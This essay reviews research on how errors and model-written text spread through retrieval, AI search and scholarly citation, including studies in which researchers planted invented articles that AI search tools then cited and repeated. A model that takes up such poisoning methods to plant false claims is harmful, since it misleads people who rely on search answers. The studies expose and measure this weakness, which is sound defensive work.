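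The phrase next turned up in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, probably because of an unrelated mix-up with "scanning electron microscopy", a standard technique. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently continued with "vegetative electron microscopy", while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In one test of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely completions all used the phrase, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Snoswell and colleagues compared what is known about the models' training data and concluded that the phrase most likely entered through Common Crawl.

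This is good evidence that the models could reproduce the phrase, but weaker evidence of how they learned it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) shows that a correct completion doesn't prove a passage was in the training data. Its examples include runs of dates and repeated headings, which a model can continue by following the pattern. A nonsense term is much harder to guess that way, so GPT-3 had probably seen it. The failure of GPT-2 and BERT is less informative, because they were also much smaller and may have seen the phrase without retaining it.

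The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" became more common in papers in the 2020s. In November 2022, a pseudonymous Russian chemist flagged its use in a paper published that year in *Environmental Science and Pollution Research*. Springer Nature retracted the paper in 2024, citing problems with peer review, references and wording across a group of articles. In February 2024, the phrase appeared in an Elsevier journal paper on plant waste and cellulose. Elsevier at first defended it as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the term.

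Nobody has shown that a model put the phrase into any of these papers. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, suggested that a model had picked it up from the 1959 article and that a network of fraudsters then plagiarised the model's text. However, most of the papers he found had Iranian authors, so the same translation error could have happened more than once, or authors could have copied earlier papers. The 2022 paper also came out before ChatGPT, although tools based on GPT-3 already existed. The evidence that models spread the phrase would be stronger if authors with no connection to Farsi or to the earlier papers used it.

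The models' behaviour fits sampling better than naive counting. The phrase is far rarer than "scanning electron microscopy", so a model that simply favoured the more common term would never produce it. But after a snippet from the old papers, the misscanned phrase may be nearly the only continuation in the corpus. So a false claim can be very rare in the record overall and still be the most likely answer to a narrow enough question.

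## What happens when models retrieve pages that models wrote

A narrow question also gives a single page a lot of influence in retrieval. If only four pages mention the official's date of birth, a search tool will probably pass all four to the model, and if a fifth page appears with the wrong date, the tool will probably pass that on too. The fifth page may itself be a model's answer. In that case the loop, unlike model collapse, needs no new round of training. Someone publishes a model's answer, a search system ranks the page, a model reads and cites it, and someone turns the new answer into another page.

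### Why search systems can rank model text higher

Many search systems use a neural retriever, a program that turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers called embeddings. It scores each passage by how well its embedding matches the question's, then ranks the passages by score. Developers often train retrievers on questions for which people have marked the relevant passages. This training raises the scores of the marked passages and lowers the scores of others.

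Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that pair human-written passages with model-written versions that have the same meaning. They scored the top five results for each question by subtracting the model-written share from the human-written share, giving more weight to higher ranks. For example, if human passages come first, third and fifth, they have 64 percent of the weight, model passages have 36 percent, and the score is 0.28. A negative score means the retriever favours model text.

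The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured model text on all 14 collections, although nine of those 70 results were not statistically significant. The preference was usually modest. On MS MARCO, a widely used collection of search questions, model text had between 51 and 56 percent of the weight. The highest share was 67 percent, on a collection about Covid-19. The other eight retrievers had mixed preferences.

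To check whether the labels were responsible, Huang and colleagues took three retrievers that had been trained without MS MARCO's labels and trained them further on those labels. All three shifted towards model text. On MS MARCO, one retriever's score fell from 0.28 to 0.01 and another's from 0.38 to −0.05.

The labels have this effect because the passages people mark as relevant differ from the rest in style as well as content. They tend to be more fluent and use slightly more specific words, as do model-written passages compared with human ones. A retriever that learns to treat fluency as a sign of relevance will therefore favour model text too. Fluency alone explains very little, since its correlation with a passage's score was only about 0.02 to 0.03. The embeddings are better evidence, because the average shift from unmarked to marked passages points partly in the same direction as the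 shift from human to model text, much more than expected by chance.

This suggests a simple repair. If v is a passage's embedding and n is the direction from human to model text, scaled to length one, a search system can use

v − (v · n) n

instead of v, which removes the part of the embedding that lies along n. On five collections, this cut the average preference to between 10 and 67 percent of its original size, depending on the retriever. Changing the passages that retrievers learn to reject during training also reduced the preference, but it made them worse at finding relevant text. Huang and colleagues did not test commercial search engines, which also weigh things like a site's reputation, so the size of the effect in everyday search is unknown.

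### An early simulation of the loop

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, simulated ten rounds of the loop using 200 factual questions from each of four standard sets. They started with a collection of human-written text. In each round, five models, including GPT-3.5, answered the questions, and their answers joined the collection that the models searched in the next round. Model text soon outranked human text in the search results.

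Adding model-written answers to the collection being searched improved the search results at first. With keyword search on one set of questions, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five results rose from 62.5 to 82 percent after the first batch was added. In later rounds, this share fell by about a fifth on two of the question sets, but the models' own answers stayed about as accurate as before.

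Both results make sense if the top pages increasingly repeat one answer. Suppose each page is right 60 percent of the time. At least one of five independent pages is right 99 percent of the time, but five copies of one page include the right answer only 60 percent of the time. A model that repeats a randomly chosen page is right 60 percent of the time in both cases, but when the pages are copies and the model is wrong, no other page contradicts it.

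### When a model reads its own articles

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) ran the loop with newer models and 1,019 questions. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents. Most questions asked for a comparison, such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?", and the rest asked for advice or explanation. Each run began with real pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited in January 2026.

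In every round, a model answered the question ten times using the pages it was given. It then expanded one or more of its answers into online articles for use in later rounds. Druck and Smith tried three versions:

- **Replace All.** New articles replaced every page in every round, for 10 rounds.
- **Replace One.** One new article replaced one original page in each round, for 20 rounds.
- **Search.** One new article per round joined a pool that kept all the original pages, and a search program chose which ten passages the model saw. This version ran for up to 30 rounds.

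A comparison question counted as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same things. Any other question counted as collapsed when GPT-5.2 judged every pair of answers it checked to be paraphrases of each other.

| Version | Runs | Collapsed before any self-written article | Collapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | 158 | 13% | 89% |
| Replace One | 368 | 7% | 87% |
| Search | 1,002 | 8% | 75% |
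| All | 1,528 | 8% | 79.6% |

Answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 collapsed in most runs with self-written articles, though Gemini's collapsed somewhat less often. Answers did not collapse in control runs without those articles.

When a single article that the model had written replaced one of the five to ten original pages, the share of comparison questions that had collapsed rose from 3 to 23 percent in the next round. Replacing every page raised it only slightly more, to 29 percent. For the other questions, one article raised the share from 21 to 51 percent.

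In the Twitch example, GPT-5.2 at first gave ten different lists of streamers. After five rounds of Replace One, every streamer appeared in either all ten lists or none. One who had been in half of the lists was now in all of them, and another who had appeared often was in none. Druck and Smith ran this question nine times, and different streamers remained each time. This fits the prediction that early accidents decide the outcome, although it is only one question. Across the comparison questions, even items that were in all ten of the first answers disappeared 7 to 10 percent of the time.

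Sampling drift would also produce different winners in different runs, but it probably can't explain how fast the answers collapsed. If each answer included an item with probability equal to its share of the ten pages in a round, an item on half of them would take more than ten rounds on average to reach all or none. In Replace All, comparison questions were collapsed for about seven of their ten rounds on average. The models also exaggerated how common items were. An item generally appeared in more answers than pages, and the number of answers levelled off once about five of ten pages mentioned it. This happened at a temperature of 1, so it doesn't depend on the low temperatures that can make a model repeat whatever most pages say.

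### Why one article has so much influence

Druck and Smith found that when original and self-written pages were both available, a model cited its own articles 39 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for other model-written pages and 7 percent for human-written pages. Quality explains part of the gap, because the self-written articles answered the question more directly and were better organized. But among pages that GPT-5.2 had given full marks for directness, organization and relevance, the model still cited its own articles 38 percent of the time and the others 13 percent.

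Druck and Smith suspect that models prefer their own writing, but can't tell whether the style or the content causes the preference. It may also matter that the model wrote the article from an answer that already combined the other pages, so it may count their evidence twice when it reads them together. A useful test, which Druck and Smith suggest as future work, would be to give the model an article in its own style that argues for a different answer.

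The results are more about the variety of answers than their truth. Druck and Smith left out questions with one correct answer because their answers should agree from the start. Dropping a streamer from a list of favourites isn't an error, and the study doesn't show how often a false claim would come to dominate the answers. Both authors work for Graphite, the marketing agency, and marketers care most about comparison questions.

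In some ways, the simulations make collapse more likely than it is on the web, because no new human-written pages appear and each model reads only its own articles. On the web, people publish answers from several models and often edit them first. The 79.6 percent figure is therefore not a forecast of how often real answers will collapse.

Chatbots already cite a lot of model text. In January 2026, 38.9 percent of the pages that ChatGPT cited for Druck and Smith's questions were wholly or partly model-written, according to the detector GPTZero. By June, the share had risen to 42.7 percent. For comparison questions alone, it rose from 41 to 46 percent. These figures are higher than the estimates for the web as a whole, but that doesn't prove that ChatGPT's search favours model text. Questions about the best product or service lead to many marketing pages, where model text is probably more common.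 No one knows how many of the cited pages ChatGPT's own models wrote, which matters because pages that a model had written itself had far more influence in the simulations than other model text.

### Why accuracy held when most sources were synthetic

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), of the South Korean search company Naver, studied questions that have correct answers. They took 1,000 questions from the MS MARCO dataset and collected ten web pages for each through Google. In each of 20 rounds, they added one article per question, written by GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model. Each article merged a random selection of the original pages and used their most distinctive keywords, as a website might to attract search traffic.

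They then ranked the pages with BM25, a standard formula that scores how well a page's words match the question, and separately with a language model. A model answered each question from the top ten pages.

| Synthetic share of all pages | Synthetic share of top ten, BM25 | Synthetic share of top ten, model ranker | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, model ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
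| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

Synthetic articles took a disproportionate share of the top results under both methods. BM25 only matches words and isn't trained on relevance labels, so even an untrained retriever can rank model text higher. Here the keywords in the articles probably helped them rank well.

Accuracy held steady because the synthetic articles were better sources than the pages they displaced. A stronger model compared each source with the reference answer and judged 66.8 percent of the articles correct, against 51.7 percent of the original pages. Many of the original pages may have been judged incorrect only because they didn't contain the answer. An article that merges several pages is more likely to include it.

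The design also protected accuracy by having every synthetic article draw directly on the original pages rather than on other synthetic articles. The experiment therefore covers only one round of rewriting. It shows that a search tool can rely mostly on second-hand pages and still answer well while writers still have the original pages to draw on. The rewritten pages add no new evidence, though.

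### What happened to deliberately false pages

Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with articles meant to mislead. A model wrote an attention-grabbing draft without seeing the original pages, then replaced names and numbers with plausible false ones. Under BM25, these articles took 24 percent of the top ten places when they made up half of all pages, and 19 percent when they made up two thirds. The model ranker kept almost all of them out of the top ten.

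The answering model used almost none of the false articles that reached it, and they never made up more than 0.5 percent of its citations. Accuracy under BM25 fell from 68.2 to 65.6 percent. Some or all of that fall could be noise, because accuracy under the model ranker varied between 66.6 and 69.0 percent even though hardly any false articles reached its top ten.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that rankers can detect falsehoods. The misleading articles lacked the keywords that helped the other synthetic articles, so they may have ranked poorly because they were a worse match for the questions. A false article built from the same keywords would be a harder test. Each question also came with ten Google results that the answering model could compare with a false article, and it may have been able to answer some questions without them. The model would have neither advantage when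 asked for the official's date of birth.

### A made-up concept in live search tools

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested what happens when false pages have little competition. They had ChatGPT draft articles, which they then edited. In April 2026, they published the articles on public websites and every day put questions to ten AI search tools: ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese services.

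The articles covered three topics. One was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an engineering concept the researchers made up. Another was whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, which many people had already written about. The third was an ergonomic keyboard that doesn't exist. Every article contained invented names or figures that appeared nowhere else, so the researchers could recognize them in the tools' answers.

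| Topic | Tools that cited an article within a week | Answers that cited one | Answers that repeated an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |

The last two columns count only answers from tools that cited the articles, starting on the day each tool first did so. Over the full week, across all tools and topics, 17.5 percent of answers cited an article and 7.5 percent repeated an invented detail. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the answers endorsed the claims. An answer could repeat a figure but include a warning that it comes from a single source.

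The most natural explanation for the difference is how much had already been written about each topic. Articles about the concept had no competition, while those about programmers had a great deal. The keyboard is harder to explain this way because nobody had written about it either. But the questions about it asked what to buy, so its articles competed with many pages about real keyboards.

Liu and colleagues then tried ten more invented subjects, including a snack shop, a television programme and a toy. For nine of them, at least three tools cited the articles. The exception was a storage box whose name the tools seem to have misread. Across all ten subjects, 32 percent of answers cited an article and 29 percent repeated an invented detail, so the keyboard's weak result was not typical of invented things. Liu and colleagues caution that the original three topics also differed in the type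 of question used, so the test can't isolate the effect of existing coverage.

The choice of website also mattered. Each tool's 20 most cited sites accounted for between 20.5 and 70.8 percent of its citations. On average, about eight of a tool's ten most cited sites let ordinary users publish. In all five paired comparisons, an article on a frequently cited site got a response before a similar article on a rarely cited one, and extra copies on the rarely cited sites did little to help. The number of copies therefore isn't a good guide to a claim's influence in retrieval, because one page on a site the tool often cites can matter more than twenty elsewhere.

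The researchers deleted their articles after 11 days, but some tools still cited them during the next four days. A false page can therefore keep affecting answers for at least a few days after its author removes it.

Marketing services already sell this kind of influence. Liu and colleagues paid one 14 dollars to promote another invented research topic. Within an hour of the posts going up, Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, cited one of them and repeated its invented details.

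### Why topics with few pages are exposed

Suppose a search tool gives a model ten random pages on a topic, or all of them if there are fewer. If one false page joins 199 others, the model has a 5 percent chance of seeing it, along with nine other pages that may contradict it. If the false page joins only eight others, the model is certain to see it. If it is the only page on the topic, the search provides no other evidence.

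When a topic is obscure or new, so few pages exist that the search tool can pass all of them to the model, and a ranking preference for model-written text hardly matters. The preference matters more for popular topics, where model-written pages can push human-written ones out of the top ten results. Popular topics are therefore more at risk of losing variety. On obscure topics, the greater risk is that a single false page determines the answer. On new topics, the model also lacks training data that could help it reject a false page.

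Garetto, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI*, modelled how answers to a brand-new question spread. There are two good answers, with qualities of 0.5 and 0.4, and a bad one with a quality of 0.1. All three are equally likely to come up at first. People then find answers through ordinary search or an AI tool and republish some of them, which makes those answers easier to find. When someone comes across an answer of quality q, the chance that they republish it is

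(q + C) / (1 + 3C),

where C measures how careless they are. At C = 0.1, people republish the best answer 46 percent of the time they see it and the bad one 15 percent. At C = 1, the figures are 38 and 28 percent, so people barely distinguish between them.

Garetto and colleagues compared three scenarios: one without AI tools, one where people reuse far more answers from ordinary search than from AI, and a future one where people rely mostly on AI and check its answers less carefully. Bad answers were about ten times as common among republished answers in the future scenario as in the other two. Limited use of AI led to slightly fewer bad answers than no AI. But the future scenario changes several things at once, including how much people use AI and how carefully they check it, so the comparison can't show which change caused the increase. The numbers are also illustrative assumptions, which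 Garetto and colleagues argue nobody could estimate reliably from existing data.

The early period is the most dangerous in this model because, while there are only a few copies of any answer, the bad one can get ahead by chance. Republishing then helps it stay ahead for a while. This happened less often when the search system was more likely to give no answer at the start, but that left more questions unanswered.

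People can take a long time to recognize a good answer. Garetto and colleagues examined 11.6 million questions on Stack Overflow, where users vote on the answers. Half of the answers that ended up with the most votes appeared within 77 minutes of the question, but for 10 percent of questions, that answer took more than a year to reach the top. In the live test, Doubao cited the made-up concept on the first day after publication, and most of the other tools that cited it did so within five days. A search tool that answers a new question in its first week often has to choose between answers that people have had little time to check.

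## How citations spread false claims in print

Scientific authors were repeating claims they hadn't checked long before search tools did. References are supposed to guard against this by telling readers where the evidence is. But a long list of references can make a claim look well supported when very few people have tested it.

### How a medical claim gained authority

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the citations behind one such claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many specialists believed that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim, with 675 citations supporting their statements. He recorded whether each citation was favourable and which papers had their own relevant experimental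 data.

Four papers that reported data had become leading authorities for the claim. All four came from one laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers reported data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven. A typical muscle sample contains thousands of fibres.

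The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to these ten papers, or about 50 each, compared with about two each for the six contrary papers. Someone who followed three of these citations at random would have had an 83 percent chance of seeing only supportive data. Two of the contrary papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones, so the laboratory's reputation can't explain the gap.

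Most of the claim's apparent support came from papers that had no data on it, which Greenberg calls amplification. He measured this by counting citation paths, the chains of references that lead from one paper to another. If C cites B and B cites A, there are three paths: C to B, B to A, and C to A through B. If each of n papers cites every earlier one, there are

n(n−1)/2 citations and 2ⁿ − n − 1 paths.

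Ten such papers have 45 citations and 1,013 paths among them, even if only the first reports an experiment. There are 256 paths from the tenth paper to the first, and the tenth person in Eyster and Rabin's queue counts the first person's signal the same number of times. In effect, a naive counter counts a piece of evidence once for every path that leads to it.

Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold to 636, while the number of supportive paths, or chains of such citations, grew 777-fold to 220,553. One review article lay on 63 percent of the paths in the network, and four reviews by a single research group lay on 95 percent.

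Some authors also misreported what their sources had found. Three papers cited a study as confirming the claim, although the study had found none of the protein or its precursor in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Within ten years, those three citations had grown into 7,848 supportive citation paths. Other authors stated as fact that the protein appears early in the disease, citing papers that had only suggested it.

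Greenberg tested whether the claim had gained its authority because contrary papers were neglected. He simulated a network in which authors who made the claim also cited the contrary evidence available at the time, and five of the six neglected papers became authorities too. This shows that the claim's standing depended on selective citation, but not that the claim was false.

Greenberg calls the result an information cascade. It fits the strict definition only loosely, because the contrary evidence was in print, whereas in a strict cascade people decide in turn without seeing each other's private signals. But the effect on readers was similar, since anyone who relied on the references would rarely have come across that evidence.

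The same pattern turns up in other fields. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation network on surgery to remove tumours that have spread to the lungs. A paper that questioned whether the operation works was cited only twice, while supporters frequently cited each other.

Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, examined the claims that irrigated farming produces 40 percent of the world's crops and uses 70 percent of the fresh water that people withdraw. They collected 3,693 documents that made one of these claims or were cited for it. Only about 1.5 percent of the documents cited as support had original data. About 80 percent of citation paths for the crop figure and 60 percent for the water figure ended in a document that gave no evidence or didn't contain the figure.

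A poorly sourced figure can still be roughly right. When Puy and colleagues recalculated the water figure from available data, 95 percent of their simulations fell between 70 and 85 percent, so 70 percent is low but not absurd. The crop figure fit the simulations less well, with four in five below 40 percent.

Confidence in the figures moved in both directions, as in the retelling experiment by Ghafouri and Ferrara. About 9 percent of paths turned a hedged figure into a firm one, and about 8 percent did the reverse.

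### What copied misprints reveal

Researchers can use misprints in citations to estimate how many authors consult the papers they cite. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury looked at 4,300 citations to a 1973 physics paper and found 196 misprints, of which only 45 were distinct. One misprinted page number appeared 78 times.

They put the chance of two authors independently making the same misprint in a four-digit page number at 1 in 10,000. That estimate is too low if only one digit is wrong, because there are 36 ways to change one digit of a four-digit number. But even at 1 in 36, coincidence would produce only about five instances of a given misprint among 196, so copying is the only plausible explanation for 78.

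At least 151 of the 196 authors must therefore have copied someone else's misprint. If the other 45 all consulted the original, the share of readers is 45/196, or 23 percent. Some of those 45 probably made a new mistake while copying, so Simkin and Roychowdhury also built a model. Each new author finds the reference in a randomly chosen earlier paper, then consults the original with probability R or copies the reference as it stands. Either way, the author adds a new misprint with probability M. In the long run, the share of references with a misprint is

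M / (R + M − MR).

The model's estimate is that 22 percent of citing authors consulted the original or another trusted source, or 17 percent after allowing for the fact that 4,300 citations may be too few for the model's long-run result to hold. The paper concludes that the share is about 20 percent.

With M at about 1 percent, as it is here, and 22 percent of authors checking, 4.6 percent of references have a misprint. If half of authors checked, the share would fall to about 2 percent, and if only 5 percent did, it would rise to about 17 percent. Authors who copy are samplers, and those who check limit how far errors spread.

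Someone who copies a reference from another list may still have read the paper and copied the reference only to save typing. Simkin and Roychowdhury think this was rare, because anyone who had looked up the paper using a wrong page number would probably have noticed the error. Their estimate is still better evidence of how people compile references than of how much they read.

It may not apply to every field either. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* describes an earlier study in which only 23 percent of citing papers repeated an error from a well-known book. The paper suggests that the earlier study underestimated copying because it assumed that everyone who copied did so directly from the book.

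### How a Wikipedia error can acquire a source

Journal papers nearly always cite earlier work, so a chain of references seldom leads back to the paper where it started. But people can edit a Wikipedia article at any time, so it can later cite a source that relied on it, creating a citation loop.

Suppose someone adds the wrong date of birth to an official's Wikipedia article without giving a source. A journalist copies the date into a newspaper profile. Later, a Wikipedia editor notices that the date has no reference, finds the profile and cites it. The date now has a respectable source, but the newspaper got it from Wikipedia.

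The second editor has followed the usual advice to cite a published source, which has made the error harder to remove. Anyone who questions the date will find the same date in both Wikipedia and a newspaper, although the newspaper has added no evidence.

Wikipedia records when each edit was made, so a reader can check whether the date was in the article before the newspaper profile came out. The check is harder if other websites have since copied the date. Deleting the date from Wikipedia doesn't remove it from the profile, where a later editor may find it.

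Wikipedia can cite unreliable pages without a citation loop, in which a page copies a claim from Wikipedia and is then cited there as a source for it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia articles and chatbots cited websites from a Russian propaganda network. Those websites had their own claims to spread.

### References to papers that don't exist

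Language models can invent the cited paper itself, whereas a misprinted reference still belongs to a real one. In a 2026 *Lancet* study, Topaz and colleagues searched about 2.5 million biomedical papers for invented references. They found 4,046 in 2,810 papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

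In an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz said the project began with his own mistake. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked every reference, but a journal editor found an invented one he had missed. His team later found a paper on a specialised area of surgery in which 18 of the 30 references they checked were invented.

Topaz also reported that invented references were about 57 percent more common in review articles than in other papers. Reviews have longer reference lists, which probably explains part of the difference. An error in a review may also spread further, because most of the citation paths for a claim can run through a few reviews, as they did in Greenberg's network.

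Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated a much larger number in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They looked up the titles of 111 million references from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, and three preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review. Some references had always failed to match a known title, usually because of formatting problems or gaps in the databases. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the failure rate before language models as a baseline and counted failures above that rate as invented references. They estimated that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trends up to August continued to the end of the year.

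Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found there in more than three years. Topaz's team counted only references it could individually identify as invented, so it must have missed some. Zhao's method would overcount if anything else made references harder to match after 2022. The true number for biomedical papers is probably somewhere in the wide range between the two. Both teams found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024.

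Language models are very likely the main cause of the rise in invented references. Zhao and colleagues found that fields whose abstracts showed more signs of model use also had more invented references, with a correlation of 0.44. These references were spread thinly over many papers rather than concentrated in a few fraudulent ones, which fits authors accepting a list of suggestions and checking only some of them.

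Counts in single fields also show a steep rise:

- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of them were from the most recent conference.
- *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 invented references in 14 computing-education papers. At the one conference with complete figures for both years, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.
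- In the Netherlands, the share of scientific articles with such references has risen sevenfold since ChatGPT came out, according to Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026).

In the computing-education study, 30 of 464 suspicious references turned out to be invented, so counting all the suspicious ones would have overstated the number of invented references about fifteenfold.

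Reports outside scientific journals have the same problem. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (Hale, 2026) describes a KPMG report that contained material a model had invented. *Education report calling for ethical AI use contains over 15 fake sources* describes a Canadian report that cited a nonexistent 2008 film called "Schoolyard Games". The same reference reportedly appears as an example in a University of Victoria style guide, which warns on its first page that many of its citations are fictitious. A person or a model had copied the example without the warning.

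A claim with an invented reference may still rest on real evidence. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the ageing brain that *PNAS* retracted in July 2026. The commentary's authors had given Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed identification numbers and asked it to format them as references. Most of the dozen or so references it produced could not be found in public databases. The authors may have had real papers in mind, but readers had no way to find them.

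Peer review catches few of these errors. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85 percent of the invented references remained. Topaz reported that 98.4 percent of the affected papers his team found had not been corrected or retracted at the time of the study, and that other authors continue to cite them.

### Do later authors cite the invented papers?

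Citing a paper that contains an invented reference is different from citing the invented paper itself. The best-documented example of an invented paper being cited is "Education governance and datafication", a 2021 article attributed to Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) recounts that in December 2025 he found it in the reference list of a paper submitted to the journal he edits, and knew at once that he had never written it. Many other papers also cited it.

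Authors may have copied the reference from each other, as they did with the misprinted page number, or models may have invented the same article many times. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarizes a study of this case that found these references combine real authors, journals, dates and keywords in predictable ways. Two authors who ask a chatbot for sources on the same subject could therefore get the same fake reference without either having seen the other's paper.

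Simkin and Roychowdhury could treat a repeated citation error as proof of copying because people rarely make the same slip by chance. Language models make similar errors because they have learned similar patterns, so a repeated fake reference is much weaker evidence of copying.

Unusual details in a reference could still distinguish copying from repeated invention. If one paper gives the fake article an odd volume number or misspells Piattoeva's name, and later papers do the same, copying is the more likely explanation. Researchers could then estimate how many authors copied the reference, much as they did for page numbers.

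Widespread copying can also make a fake article harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. This rule is sensible for obscure books and reports that are missing from databases, but it would also accept a fake article once enough authors had copied the citation.

Models might eventually learn fake references from the papers that contain them. *GhostCite* (2026) warns of this but does not show that it has happened. It would be difficult to show, because a model might produce the same fake reference without having seen it.

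### Do models favour famous researchers?

Researchers neglected the contrary papers in Greenberg's study partly because few others had cited them. Language models could make this worse if they mainly suggest work that is already well known.

Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that invented references tend to name prominent researchers. When an invented reference named a real researcher, that person had on average published 69 percent more papers and received 58 percent more citations than the researchers in comparable real references. The real references in papers that contained invented ones also tended to name prominent researchers.

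The evidence from real references is limited. Authors who cited invented papers had usually published much less than their peers, and newcomers to a field may know mostly its famous names even without using a chatbot. The study also measured the fame of researchers rather than of individual papers. A better test would be to ask models for sources on a disputed claim, such as the one about β amyloid, and see whether they suggest the papers that contradict it.

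### Citing pages without opening them

Search tools also cite sources they haven't opened. RESONEO's *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026) followed 58,000 web addresses that ChatGPT retrieved. ChatGPT cited about 5,000 of them in its answers but opened only 760, so it cited at least about 85 percent of its sources without opening them. For those, it usually had only a title, an address and about 200 characters of text.

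The similarity to the estimate that 80 percent of authors don't consult the original is a coincidence. An extract of 200 characters may be enough to support a simple fact, but it won't include a hedge or a source given further down the page. RESONEO is a search-marketing firm, and other search tools may work differently.

Search tools can also make copies look like original sources. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports a March 2025 test in which eight tools were asked to identify news articles from excerpts. Some tools made up links, and some cited republished copies instead of the originals. A reader who sees a copy cited under another outlet's name may mistake it for a separate report. The tools have changed a lot since then, so the test is weak evidence of how often this happens now.

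### A website of invented statistics

*I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* (2026) describes StateGlobe, a website Metehan Yesilyurt built that year to see which automated programs would visit it. He combined 300 topics, such as marketing budgets, with 200 countries, and had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, write a page for each combination. He prompted the model for 2026 projections based on industry trends. Each page had five statistics, so the site had about 300,000. Generating the pages took less than half an hour and cost about $10.

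No other website linked to StateGlobe when it went online, and Yesilyurt had not submitted it to Google. OpenAI's web crawler, GPTBot, still made more than 29,000 requests in the first 12 hours. If each request was for a different page, they covered nearly half the site. He checked the visitors' network addresses against OpenAI's published list to exclude traffic falsely identified as GPTBot.

These visits don't show that ChatGPT used the statistics. GPTBot collects pages that OpenAI may later use for training, but developers discard much of what their crawlers collect. A different program, ChatGPT-User, fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question. In a three-hour period for which Yesilyurt gives separate figures, GPTBot made more than 5,200 requests and ChatGPT-User made one. He doesn't report any answer that cited the site or any model that had learned from it.

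Visitors could read a notice on the homepage explaining that the site was an experiment, but Yesilyurt deliberately hid it from crawlers, so GPTBot received only the statistics. He works for Peec AI, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, so he has a professional interest in showing that crawlers matter. He expected Google to remove most of the pages from its search results within a few months.

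### A company that existed mostly on its website

A ProPublica reporter came close to printing a false claim in 2026. He and his colleagues were investigating John Calce, a Texas businessman who seemed to have spent years struggling to fund an oil refinery. Shortly before publication, they looked up another company Calce had registered, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. Its website described a global business with more than 850 employees and storage for 28 million barrels of oil. If this was true, they had badly misjudged Calce.

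Google's AI Overview, the model-written answer above its search results, presented the company as genuine. When the reporter searched for an award mentioned on the website, without naming the company, the Overview listed Brownsville as a notable recent winner. Someone checking the website's claims could easily have mistaken this for independent confirmation, though it apparently came from the same website.

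The reporters had doubts because they could find no trace of the company's executives elsewhere. They called its offices in four countries, but none of the numbers worked. Other directories listed the Texas numbers as belonging to a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a medical practice. The website's code contained a message telling its creator to request a missing feature "in your next prompt", and the site's domain registration led to a company that sells an AI website builder.

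The company was legally registered, but almost everything on the website appears to have been fictional. Nobody has established who made the site or why, and a lawyer for Calce's refinery company denied any connection with it. The finished story covered the website in one paragraph and did not repeat its claims as fact. Google responded that high-quality pages may not exist for such uncommon searches. The test with the made-up engineering concept exposed the same weakness.

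A journalist in a hurry might have printed the number of employees. The Overview could then have cited the newspaper as well as the website, which would have made the citations circular. The evidence that prevented this came from telephone calls, company records and the website's code, none of which depended on the claims being checked.
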